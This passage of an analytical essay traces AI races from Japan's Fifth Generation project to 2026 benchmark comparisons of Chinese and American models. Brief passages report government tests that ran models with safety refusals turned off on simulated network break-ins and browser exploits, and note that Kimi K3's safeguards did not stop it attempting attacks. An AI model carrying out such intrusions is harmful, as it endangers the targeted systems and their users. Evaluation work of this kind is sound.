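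The United States mounted the largest response. Its military research agency, DARPA (the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency), put an additional $1 billion into a programme called Strategic Computing, which ran from 1983 to 1993. Roland (2002) shows in *Strategic Computing* that Japan's project did more to win support for the programme than to inspire it. Robert Kahn, who ran DARPA's computing office, first suggested a large new effort in the autumn of 1981, just as Japan was unveiling its plans, but Roland treats the timing as a coincidence.

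In his written proposal of September 1982, Kahn cited competition from Japan. He warned that the Japanese planned to spend five times as much as the United States on general AI technology and had already overtaken it in memory chips. The next draft, in May 1983, presented the Soviet Union as the main rival. The executive summary of the published plan, DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), does not mention Japan. It promises a self-driving reconnaissance vehicle, a computerised assistant for pilots and a system for managing naval battles.

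Congress cared more about Japan. Edward Feigenbaum, a computer scientist whose work DARPA had long funded, warned in a 1983 book with Pamela McCorduck that Japan was about to take a commanding lead in AI. Other computer scientists called him "chicken little", but legislators took him seriously. A senior House staff member told DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, to spend substantially more than the $50 million he had requested for the first year.

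Cooper and Kahn had returned from Japan believing that the Japanese were far behind and on the wrong path, but they still presented Japan as a threat. "We trundled out the Japanese as the arch-enemies," Cooper later admitted to Roland. Congress approved the programme in December 1983, when the Japanese project was in its second year and had little to show.

Critics had trouble slowing the programme. A group of computer professionals objected that it would lead to weapons that killed without human control, but their opposition raised its standing in the Pentagon. Frederick Brooks, who had led the software work for IBM's System/360, doubted that AI was ready and feared "wasting a generation of our brightest young scientists". He recommended building on microcomputers, which the market was already improving. But his dissent appeared in an appendix to a December 1984 report, long after Congress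 had approved the money. The programme never produced the promised machine intelligence, and DARPA turned to high-performance computing.

American companies also formed a research consortium, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation, which invested $300 million over eight years. In Britain, a government committee under John Alvey of British Telecom reported in October 1982. Alvey (1983) states in *UK response to the 'fifth generation'* that the government set up the committee because of the Japanese programme. Elektor's *Computers of tomorrow* (1986) puts the resulting Alvey programme at £350 million, of which industry paid £150 million. At mid-1980s exchange rates, that was roughly twice the cost of the whole Japanese project, although the Alvey programme covered a wider field. Japan had invited Britain to join the Fifth Generation project before Britain decided to compete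 with it.

*Project START* counts ESPRIT, the European Community's research programme, as another response to Japan's Fifth Generation project. The project was probably only one reason for ESPRIT, because European officials were already worried about both American and Japanese competition.

Japan's success in memory chips made it reasonable to take the country's next plan seriously, but the Fifth Generation project had achieved almost nothing when foreign governments decided how to respond. DARPA alone went on to spend more than twice as much as Japan did. In the 1950s, the United States raced to build missiles because it overestimated the Soviet Union. This time, the people running the American programme had a fairly accurate view of Japan and still encouraged the alarm because it brought in money. Better intelligence about a follower may not calm a race if the officials who have it benefit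 from the race.

### Deep learning and Chinese face recognition

The AI that eventually worked learned from examples instead of following hand-written rules, and it ran on chips made for video games. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network in ImageNet, a contest to identify what photographs show. A neural network is a program with millions of numbers that training changes a little at a time to reduce its mistakes. Their network's five best guesses missed the right answer 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Training took less than a week on two graphics cards.

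The team published its method and code, the organisers of ImageNet had already released more than a million labelled photographs for training, and a follower could buy the hardware in a shop. By contrast, the Soviet engineers who copied IBM had the manuals but had to rebuild most of the underlying technology.

Face recognition needed one further idea, which was to train a network to turn each photograph of a face into a list of perhaps a hundred numbers. Training makes the lists similar for photographs of the same person and different for photographs of different people, so the system can identify a stranger by finding the nearest list in a database. American researchers had also published a standard test, in which a program decides whether two photographs show the same person, so any laboratory could measure how far behind it was and try again.

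In 2014 Facebook reported 97.35% accuracy on this test, about as good as a human. Within months a team led by Tang Xiaoou at the Chinese University of Hong Kong passed 99%. Tang founded SenseTime that year. In 2015 researchers at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing found a way to train networks with more than a hundred layers, and soon nearly everyone in the field used it. One of the Microsoft researchers, Jian Sun, then joined Megvii, a Chinese face-recognition company. The term "follower" therefore only partly fits Chinese computer vision. Chinese companies built on a breakthrough made in Canada, but Chinese researchers were improving the methods almost from the start, some of them in an American company's laboratory.

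Chinese companies went furthest in deployment. Police forces bought face recognition for their camera networks, and payment apps used it to check customers' identities. The economists Martin Beraja, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found that companies whose police contracts gave them access to more surveillance video went on to develop more commercial software than those with less access. By 2018 Yitu, a company in Shanghai, was at or near the top of the American government's accuracy tests for face recognition. The Chinese state also used the technology to track Uyghurs in Xinjiang.

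Fast scaling did not guarantee profits. SenseTime lost billions of yuan a year for several years after going public in 2021. Its rivals had access to the same published methods.

### AlphaGo and the 2017 plan

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol 4–1 at the board game Go. Within days the South Korean government announced that it would put 1 trillion won, about $860 million, into AI over five years. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat China's Ke Jie, the world number one, 3–0 in the Chinese town of Wuzhen, and the authorities there stopped live broadcasts of the match. Two months later China's State Council published a plan to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

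The investor Kai-Fu Lee called AlphaGo China's "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed the United States in 1957. The matches probably had a smaller effect, making AI more urgent and easier to explain to officials. The Wuzhen match cannot have started China's national plan, which would have taken longer than two months to write, and the government had already listed AI among its priorities in July 2015. AlphaGo's influence is clearer in South Korea, because the money followed so quickly.

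DeepMind described AlphaGo's method in a scientific journal in January 2016, which let engineers elsewhere build on it. In March 2017, about a year later, a Go program from the Chinese company Tencent won a major computer tournament in Tokyo. Tencent had worked from the published description, without DeepMind's code.

People in the United States treated the Chinese plan almost as a forecast. Eric Schmidt, then the chairman of Google's parent company, predicted in November 2017 that China would catch up by 2020 and be better by 2025. Congress created a commission on AI and national security the next year, and Schmidt chaired it. As with Japan, people relied heavily on an announced goal when they should have looked for evidence of progress. China was a stronger follower than Japan had been, with good researchers and a huge market, but Schmidt was still wrong about 2025. Google researchers had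 published the Transformer design a few weeks before the Chinese plan appeared.

### Does it matter who invents first?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding thinks both alarms were about the wrong thing. His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* concerns general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which keep improving, have uses across the economy and make other inventions more valuable. He argues that the countries that gain most are those that adopt such a technology widely, whoever invented it. Ding calls this spread through an economy "diffusion", but "adoption" is clearer because "diffusion" can also mean copying from a leader.

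In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemistry, but the United States spread machine tools through many industries and became more productive. In the 1980s, Japan led in consumer electronics, but American companies used computers more widely and had a productivity boom in the 1990s. In Ding's account, a successful Fifth Generation would not have helped Japan much unless ordinary businesses had found uses for logic machines. He argues that adoption depends above all on having many competent engineers, and less on a few brilliant ones.

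*China's Challenges and Capabilities in Human Capital for General-Purpose Technologies* (Ding, 2023) applied this to China by sorting the indicators in a global innovation index into two groups.

| Measure (2020 index, average world rank) | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Ability to innovate | 13.8 | 11.9 |
| Ability to adopt | 47.2 | 26.9 |

China had nearly matched the United States at inventing technology but was far behind at adopting it. Mobile payments were an exception, and face recognition looks like another. Chinese businesses had been slow to take up cloud computing and industrial software. Only 29 Chinese universities employed anyone who had published at a leading AI conference, compared with 159 American ones. These figures are old, and the result depends on how Ding grouped the indicators. Still, they are a good reason not to judge a whole economy by its best-known AI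 products.

Drezner, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, raise several objections to Ding's argument. Daniel Drezner points out that general-purpose technologies are hard to recognise until decades later, when it is too late for policy. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen want to know in advance which institutions make adoption work, instead of inferring it from the countries that succeeded. David Kang has a simpler explanation for Japan falling short of the United States: it had far fewer people and put off economic reforms. Ding replies that Japan came close anyway. In the early 1990s its output per person reached about 85% of the American level and its total output 71%, while China's total is now around 65%.

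Kang's objection is serious, because only a handful of great powers have ever been in this position and each differed from its rivals in many ways. But even a modest version of Ding's argument matters for the race. If the economic gains from AI take decades and depend on millions of users, a leader that gives up a few months at the frontier loses little of those gains, and a fast follower can do well without ever being first.

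Ding limits the claim to economic growth and says it has less bearing on military power or control of supply chains. AI may also break the pattern in a way that electricity could not. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI could drive its own adoption by replacing workers and reproducing itself. If so, the long delay between invention and use, which gave earlier followers time to catch up, might become very short.

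## What governments and laboratories say they are trying to do

China's official AI plans now set numerical targets for adoption and vaguer ones for invention, much as Ding would recommend. Some of the country's leading laboratories openly pursue a different goal.

### From first mover to widespread use

China's cabinet, the State Council, treated following other countries as a temporary stage in its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017). It wanted a "first-mover advantage" and planned for China to match the most advanced countries by 2020, lead the world in some technologies by 2025 and become the main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It also planned for the core AI industry to grow from 150 billion yuan in 2020 to over 1 trillion in 2030. The council claimed that China led the world in speech and image recognition, but admitted that the country lacked major original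 results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips.

The main policy today, the State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), usually called AI+, promotes the use of AI in science, industry, consumption, welfare, government and international cooperation. The council wants smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to pass 70% penetration by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Smart devices include phones, computers and cars with AI in them, so people could meet a good part of the target by replacing their old phones.

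As Transformer points out, the AI+ document never mentions artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people can. But the council leaves plenty of room for frontier work by promising support for new model designs and very large computing clusters, and by encouraging researchers to explore AI's "uncharted territories".

In March 2026, China's legislature adopted the country's five-year plan for 2026 to 2030. In DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, up from six in the previous one. The new plan refers to AGI only once, in a cautious phrase about exploring paths towards "general-purpose AI". The government's 2026 work report does not mention AGI. Johanna Costigan, another contributor, infers that officials consider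 AGI a worthwhile goal for researchers but not an urgent one.

### What the heads of laboratories want

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek with money from his hedge fund. In a July 2024 interview, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said that "Chinese AI can't be in the position of following forever". People often put China one or two years behind the United States, he argued, but the real gap was between originality and imitation.

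Liang also explained why so many Chinese companies followed anyway. For thirty years they had made money by applying other people's inventions, and they had come to expect better technology to arrive by itself. Liang thought they had enough capital but lacked confidence and didn't know how to organise talented researchers. His interviewer added that a new generation of models appears every few months, so a company can wait for it and concentrate on applications.

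Most Chinese developers at the time were copying the design of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. Liang thought this was reasonable for a company that wanted to release applications quickly. But DeepSeek wanted to build AGI, and he estimated that China's best laboratories needed about four times as much computing power as the world's best to get the same result. By his estimate, weaker model designs and training methods doubled the computing power needed, and less efficient use of data doubled it again.

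By 2026 Liang's aims had become more specific. In May he spoke to potential investors for nearly four hours, and in July a transcript spread on Chinese social media. According to ifeng's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议内容曝光* (2026), Liang called AGI the company's only main line of work. He expected agents to be followed by models that keep learning on the job, then by AI that improves itself and helps people develop better AI, and finally by robots. DeepSeek had given up video generation and other popular products to concentrate on AGI. Liang believed that larger models would be better, and said the current model was only as large as DeepSeek's computing power allowed.

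Yet his stated target was to cut the gap with the United States to six months, or even three, with a fraction of the computing power, which would still leave DeepSeek a follower.

DeepSeek has not confirmed the leaked transcript of founder Liang Wenfeng's remarks (Feng, 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*), but it is probably genuine in substance. *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Liang postponed a round of investment after complaining that his remarks had become public. A month before the leak, *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026) reported that he kept telling investors about his commitment to AGI, though he had a reason to sound ambitious because he was asking them for money.

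Other Chinese executives and scientists disagree about the goal and how to reach it. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that AGI would be only the beginning and that the final goal was superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Robin Li, who runs the search company Baidu, took nearly the opposite view, calling foundation models "worthless" without applications (quoted in Carchidi and Soliman, 2024, *The Role of the Middle East in the US-China Race*).

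Song-Chun Zhu, who leads the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, wants general AI. But he argues that China should also try routes other than large language models, such as modelling human cognition and learning from small amounts of data (interview summarised in Yuan 2025, *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*). The neuroscientist Mu-ming Poo defends something close to fast following. In an interview translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, he says DeepSeek's R1 model shows that development "from 1 to 100" may matter more than development "from 0 to 1".

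### Is China racing for AGI?

People who think so can cite Liang, Wu and the 2017 plan. According to the defence publisher Janes, the new five-year plan also gives priority to AI and autonomous systems in modernising the armed forces. But a government that expected the first country with AGI to dominate the world would presumably gather its scarce chips in one or two places, and Transformer finds no concerted move to do that. China's effort also doesn't look much like a national crash programme, since *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes dozens of Chinese companies building competitive models, including the food-delivery company Meituan.

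The best case that China is in a different race comes from Chan (2026), a Brookings researcher, who told a US House committee that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI. They want AI to improve manufacturing, health care and other sectors, and the industry as a whole is competing to make models more efficient, get people to adopt them and put AI into physical products. The Chinese company Unitree reported making more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and robotics is a key target for a new $138 billion state venture fund.

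Chan also compares spending. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft spent roughly $80 billion in 2025 alone, and the four largest American cloud companies planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026. China's spending seems too low for an all-out race for AGI, but this doesn't prove a lack of interest, because a company that can't buy the chips it wants will also spend less. Chan attributes China's approach to both government priorities and shortages of chips and capital.

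China's adoption targets are also an unreliable guide to whether it aims to build AGI. Chorzempa points out that the five-year plan closely resembles the American government's AI Action Plan of 2025. Both governments want faster development and wider use, and both like open models. President Trump's advisers often describe winning as getting the world to run on American technology, and one of them, Sriram Krishnan, has called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. Yet American companies are widely understood to be trying to build it.

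The documents best support a third possibility, that the government and the laboratories want different things. According to Costigan, Chinese companies are free to talk about AGI as long as it doesn't become the country's only approach. Chan similarly distinguishes policymakers from companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba.

Hao Chen, who with Rithmire described China's strategy as "diffusion-forward", sees no contradiction between pursuing AGI and promoting adoption. In the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, he says that a model that understood the physical world would greatly help China's robot makers. He adds that when the central government makes a technology a national campaign, it can mobilise officials and investors on an enormous scale. So a government that is content with adoption now might give AGI strong support fairly quickly if it changed its mind.

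Whether following is a choice therefore depends on who is following. The ministries' interest in adoption looks like a choice, because the 2017 plan set targets for AI industries and applications five years before the United States restricted sales of AI chips. For a company that sells applications, following is a business decision. DeepSeek follows more from constraint than from choice, and Liang hopes the constraint is temporary.

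DeepSeek matters most for the argument about slowing AI development. If American laboratories stopped, a company that only wanted good applications might be satisfied with the models it had. DeepSeek might continue, because its founder, Liang Wenfeng, has a list of things to try next, though he may not have the chips to try them quickly.

### How much a plan reveals

Governments often plan what companies are already doing. *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (Triolo and Goodrich, 2018) points out that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government's 2017 plan, so their later success is poor evidence that the plan worked. Officials also miss their targets. China aimed to match the leaders by 2020, but its best language models still trail by months.

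A country can have a strategy of adoption without being good at adopting. In the DigiChina collection, Kendra Schaefer cites a Chinese state-backed think tank that put cloud use at about 28% in China and 60% in the United States. Ding had identified this as one of China's weaknesses, and it has evidently persisted.

Plans are more useful as a guide to what officials will pay for. Charles Sun, also in the DigiChina collection, describes how this works with chips. The finance ministry has proposed that government buyers treat domestic products as 20% cheaper than their actual price when comparing bids. Subsidies have reportedly cut electricity costs by up to half for some data centres that use Chinese AI processors. Zhipu AI adapted its models to Chinese chips before the five-year plan was final, without being ordered to, because large public contracts more or less required it.

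Omissions are harder to interpret. A government with a secret AGI project would leave it out of a published plan, though it would have trouble hiding the large number of chips involved from its own companies, which are all short of them. None of these documents covers how Chinese leaders would respond if the United States slowed down or suddenly pulled far ahead, which is the most important question here, and the leaders may not know themselves.

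### What other followers pay for

Most other governments with AI ambitions say they want "sovereign" AI, meaning systems that a foreign government or company can't switch off, but they are buying quite different things. The table lists what governments and companies have themselves announced.

| Follower | Main things it funds | Announced in 2025 or for 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Own models, chips to run them | About 10 trillion won of public money for AI in 2026, three times the 2025 figure |
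| Japan | Own chips, some own models | About ¥1.2 trillion for chips and AI in the industry ministry's 2026 budget |
| UAE | Data centres, some own models | A 5-gigawatt campus, with the first 200 megawatts due in 2026 |
| Saudi Arabia | Data centres, an Arabic model | 1.9 gigawatts of data centres by 2030 |
| India | Cheap access to chips, own models | About 38,000 shared AI chips by late 2025 |
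| France | Data centres, one national champion | €109 billion of mostly private investment |
| EU | Shared computing centres | €20 billion in the first plan for "gigafactories", February 2025 |

These figures mix public budgets, private pledges and electricity capacity, so they can't rank the countries, but they give some idea of what each is attempting. South Korea comes closest to the fast-follower strategy. In 2025 its government chose five teams to build Korean foundation models and planned to drop the weaker ones in stages. Japan has put much more of its money into Rapidus, a new company that is trying to make advanced chips, returning to the industry where Japan once overtook the United States.

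In the Gulf, spending does not match stated aims. Carchidi and Soliman write that the UAE and Saudi Arabia each want their own AI industry and hope to lead the region. Both have trained models, but the largest projects are data centres full of American chips, and American companies will use much of the capacity. France has a serious model developer in Mistral, but foreign investors, with the UAE among the biggest, promised a large part of the country's €109 billion in AI investment.

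None of these governments seriously claims that it will overtake the United States. Nearly all of them buy chips from the American company Nvidia, and some provide land and electricity for American laboratories, so they matter to the race between the United States and China more as customers and hosts than as competitors.

### How Americans came to call it a race

According to Transformer, American companies soon found the alarm over China's 2017 plan useful. That year Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018, when senators were questioning Mark Zuckerberg about a privacy scandal at Facebook, he warned that restrictions on technologies such as face recognition would let Chinese competitors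 get ahead.

The heads of two military suppliers, Palantir and Scale AI, also pressed the Pentagon to do more with AI because of China. Both companies won contracts, worth up to $10 billion for Palantir and $249 million for Scale. In 2021 the national commission that Schmidt chaired recommended a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips and equipment to China in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

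The idea of a race to AGI in particular took hold after that. In 2024 Amodei proposed that a group of democracies should scale up AI quickly while denying rivals access to chips. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants to beat China. He then started a fund that reportedly manages over $1.5 billion and invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres.

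Trump's officials continued to invoke the race, but used it to justify different policies. They withdrew Biden's safety reporting rules and titled their 2025 plan "Winning the Race". The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had already paid for a campaign against a Californian bill on safety testing, arguing that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". Others have cited the race as a reason to withhold chips from China, but Nvidia, which wanted to sell them there, argued that America wins by sharing its technology with the world.

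This is good evidence that the story has served the industry, but weaker evidence that it is false, since a company can profit from a correct warning. The critics have connections too. Transformer discloses that its main funder also supported two of the research organisations that shaped Biden's policy.

Arbel and Tokson (2026) attack the idea of an AI race more directly in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, arguing that a race needs a finish line and AI has none. An American advance also helps China catch up, as happened with reasoning models. Their argument is weakest on AI that speeds up AI research. They expect diminishing returns to keep any lead temporary. They may be right, but if not, a lead of a few months could become a large one.

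They also worry that officials who believe in a race will create one. Parts of the American government have already drawn conclusions about safety from that belief. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where imperfect alignment means that AI systems might not do what people intend.

A government's talk of a race can also affect debate in the rival country. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, was at an AI conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration published its AI plan in July 2025. A Chinese participant pointed to the plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, and said it made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safeguards.

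## How far behind the followers are

In 2026, estimates of how far China trailed the United States in AI ranged from a few weeks to nine months, sometimes for the same model. Much of the disagreement comes from how people measure the lag. Tests produce scores, so people have to convert a difference in scores into months.

### From test scores to months

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks that testers give to many models. A single benchmark covers one kind of work, and a laboratory can train its model to do well on it. Some testers therefore keep their tasks private, and others combine many benchmarks into an index.

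The simplest index is a weighted average. The index from Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, gives 58% of its weight to agents and short coding problems, according to scaling01, who thinks it measures everyday usefulness better than general ability. A weighted average also ignores how hard each test is.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index avoids that problem with a method from school examinations, item response theory, which estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tests together. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses a similar method. In the version that CAISI (2026) describes, a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty d with probability

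1/(1 + e^(−(θ − d))).

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty by finding the values that best explain which tasks each model solved. On this scale, a model solves half of the tasks whose difficulty equals its ability and 73% of those one unit easier.

A gap in scores can be converted to months by finding when the leader's best model had the follower's current score. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, and Epoch AI gives it 139.3 points. OpenAI's o1-mini had reached 136.6 points on 12 September 2024, and o1 reached 142.7 on 17 December. R1's score falls between these two, so it was between 1.1 and 4.3 months behind. If the frontier rose in a straight line between the two American models, it passed R1's level in late October, about 2.9 months before R1's release.

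A trend line gives another estimate. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared. R1 was 3.3 points below o1, a gap that also takes about 2.9 months to close at that pace. The two methods often agree less closely. The margin of error on R1's score runs from 136.9 to 141.2, a range equal to nearly four months of progress, so estimates of the lag are much less exact than a decimal place suggests.

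### Replications since 2020

| American model | Chinese counterpart | Time between them | How they compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | Huawei's PanGu-α, April 2021 | 11 months | Slightly more parameters, much less training text |
| ChatGPT, November 2022 | Baidu's Ernie Bot, March 2023 | 3.5 months | Clearly weaker |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | DeepSeek R1, January 2025 | 4 months | Near the full o1 in mathematics and coding |

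GPT-3 was the first language model to write fluently on almost any subject. Huawei responded by training a slightly larger model on its own chips, but that model was not as good.

The time between the launches of ChatGPT and Ernie Bot is misleadingly short. Baidu's Robin Li presented Ernie Bot with recorded demonstrations, and the company's shares fell while he was speaking. Baidu did not open it to the general public until the end of August 2023, nine months after ChatGPT's release, and by then OpenAI had released GPT-4. Launch dates show how quickly a follower can release something similar, but it may take much longer to release something as good.

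R1 was a much closer match, and DeepSeek published the model's parameters and an account of how it had trained them. A week later, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in a day, as investors wondered whether good AI needed so many chips. In *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, Chow (2026) traces how estimates of the US lead shrank from at least three years, according to some experts in late 2022, to months after R1 and weeks in July 2026.

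The measured lag has shrunk much less than that, and the gap in capability may have shrunk less still. Epoch AI finds that the frontier began advancing 90% faster in April 2024, which implies that it had been gaining about 7 points a year before then. At that pace, the longest Chinese lag since 2023, 14 months, equaled 8 or 9 points. At the present pace, the average lag of seven months equals about 8, so China could have halved its lag without getting any closer in capability.

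### DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks, two of them not public. It found that V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then eight months old. DeepSeek's own results put V4 level with American models that were two months old. CAISI's figure deserves more weight because CAISI committed to its tests in advance, whereas a developer can publish only the results that make its model look good.

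The best American model, GPT-5.5, scored 1,260 on CAISI's scale, well ahead of V4's 800. Each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5 should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 has a 50% chance of solving.

Zhipu AI released GLM-5.2 in June. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software largely on its own.

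Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 on 16 July. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, more than any earlier open-weight model. Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both less than six weeks old. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasts this with the estimates of a six-to-12-month American lead that had reassured American officials. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

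scaling01 estimates from the Artificial Analysis index that Kimi K3 is only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind. But a preliminary calculation on Epoch AI's index gives K3 155.5 points, which places it between two OpenAI models from February and March and implies a lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi also rejects the idea that China had caught up and estimates a lag of at least four months, with six as the best guess.

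| Chinese model, 2026 | Measure | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | DeepSeek's own choice of tests | About 2 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April | CAISI's tests | About 8 |
| Kimi K3, July | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2–1.6 |
| Kimi K3, July | Epoch AI's index, preliminary | 4.4–5.3 |
| GLM-5.3, August | Epoch AI's index for hacking and cyber defence | 6–7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October | British government's simulated networks | About 4 |

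The measured lag also depends on the date. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that K3 had dropped to ninth place by mid-September because Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceX's AI division had all released new models. In October its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was back in fourth place, 3 points behind the best American model (박, 2026, *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권*). The lag drops on the day of a big Chinese release and then grows until the next one, and people talk about it most just after it has dropped.

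Averages avoid this problem, but Epoch AI's averages in months and in points are hard to reconcile. Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models, which are mostly Chinese, have been four months and 8 points behind since January 2026. An earlier edition put them three months and 7 points behind. Epoch AI compares 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart. By Epoch AI's own scores, the Kimi models of January and April 2026 were each at least five months behind. Four months therefore looks like an underestimate for the first part of the year, though the margins of error are wide enough that it could be right.

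### How China can be 3% and eight months behind

Bloomberg Intelligence, a research service, put the performance gap at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June, after a year in which it had averaged 10–15%. The gap fell to about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). The same article cites Stanford University's AI Index, which had put the American lead at 2.7% in March. These percentages conflict with each other and with the estimates in months.

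The choice of tests can explain differences of this size. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. CAISI's results for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro include both saturated benchmarks and harder ones.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| PUMaC, competition mathematics | 96% | 96% |
| OTIS-AIME, competition mathematics | 100% | 97% |
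| SMT, competition mathematics | 99% | 96% |
| GPQA-Diamond, science questions | 96% | 90% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% |
| PortBench, rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond, hacking challenges | 71% | 32% |

V4 trailed by an average of 3 percentage points on the mathematics and science tests and by 35 on the other three. Averaging only the mathematics and science scores would make the gap look small, though CAISI puts V4 eight months behind.

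A percentage point also matters more when scores are close to 100%. Going from 97% to 99% triples the odds of solving a task, as does going from 50% to 75%. Percentages mean even less for ratings based on people's votes, because their zero is arbitrary. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reports that in July K3 scored 1,679 and Fable 5 scored 1,631 on Arena, where people vote between two models' work. These ratings were for front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see). K3's 48-point lead was 3% of the rating, and on the usual scale it means that voters would prefer K3's work about 57% of the time.

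The fall from 6% to 3% is decent evidence that Chinese models got closer on the tests Bloomberg Intelligence uses, but it does not show that the lag halved.

### Closer in coding than in mathematics or hacking

K3 also matched Fable 5 at writing fast code for AI chips, which helps a laboratory run its own experiments. But it solved only about 39% of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics questions. According to scaling01, K3 did worse on FrontierMath than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older.

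One likely reason is that a computer can run a program and check the result, so a laboratory can train a model on coding by trial and error at little cost. Popular coding tests are also public, which gives developers a target. Distillation may add to the effect. V4 scored 74% on a well-known public coding test, against 81% for GPT-5.5, but did much worse on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. So the small gap in coding may come partly from training for familiar tests.

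K3 was well behind the best American models at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a joint test by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which models attempted a 32-step break-in to a simulated company network. The best American models got to step 28.5 on average, K3 to step 17 and GLM-5.2 to step 11. In another test, the models had to turn 41 known flaws in Google's Chrome browser into working attacks. The best American models gained full control, the most serious outcome, in 20 cases on average, and K3 never did.

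Later Chinese models did better. Barry bases the estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* on GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released in August. Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, did about as well on three new simulated networks as Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 from June, according to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). AISI concludes that open-weight models' lag in hacking has stayed roughly the same since July, when it estimated the lag at four to seven months. The lag had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

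### The same model under different conditions

A model can usually solve more problems when it has more tokens to reason with, so its score depends on the token budget testers set, as well as the instructions and software tools they choose. CAISI thinks these choices explain why its scores on the public coding test tend to be lower than other testers'. All of K3's published results came from its highest effort setting, which according to thezvi typically uses many more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in similar tests. This makes K3 look closer to those models than it would be at equal cost.

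Hacking tests that use only public versions can make American models look weaker than they are, because American companies build those versions to refuse many hacking requests. AISI and CAISI therefore tested versions with these safeguards turned off. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. Refusals by American models may be one reason why DeepSeek came second overall in Artificial Analysis's cybersecurity ranking in October, although government tests kept finding a lag of months.

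### Unreleased models and the next match

Nearly all these measurements compare models that the public can use, and the best American models may not be among them. Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but the company announced it only on 7 April, for selected partners. The public got a model of about that strength, Fable 5, on 9 June. If the February version was already that strong, the actual frontier was three and a half months ahead of the public one.

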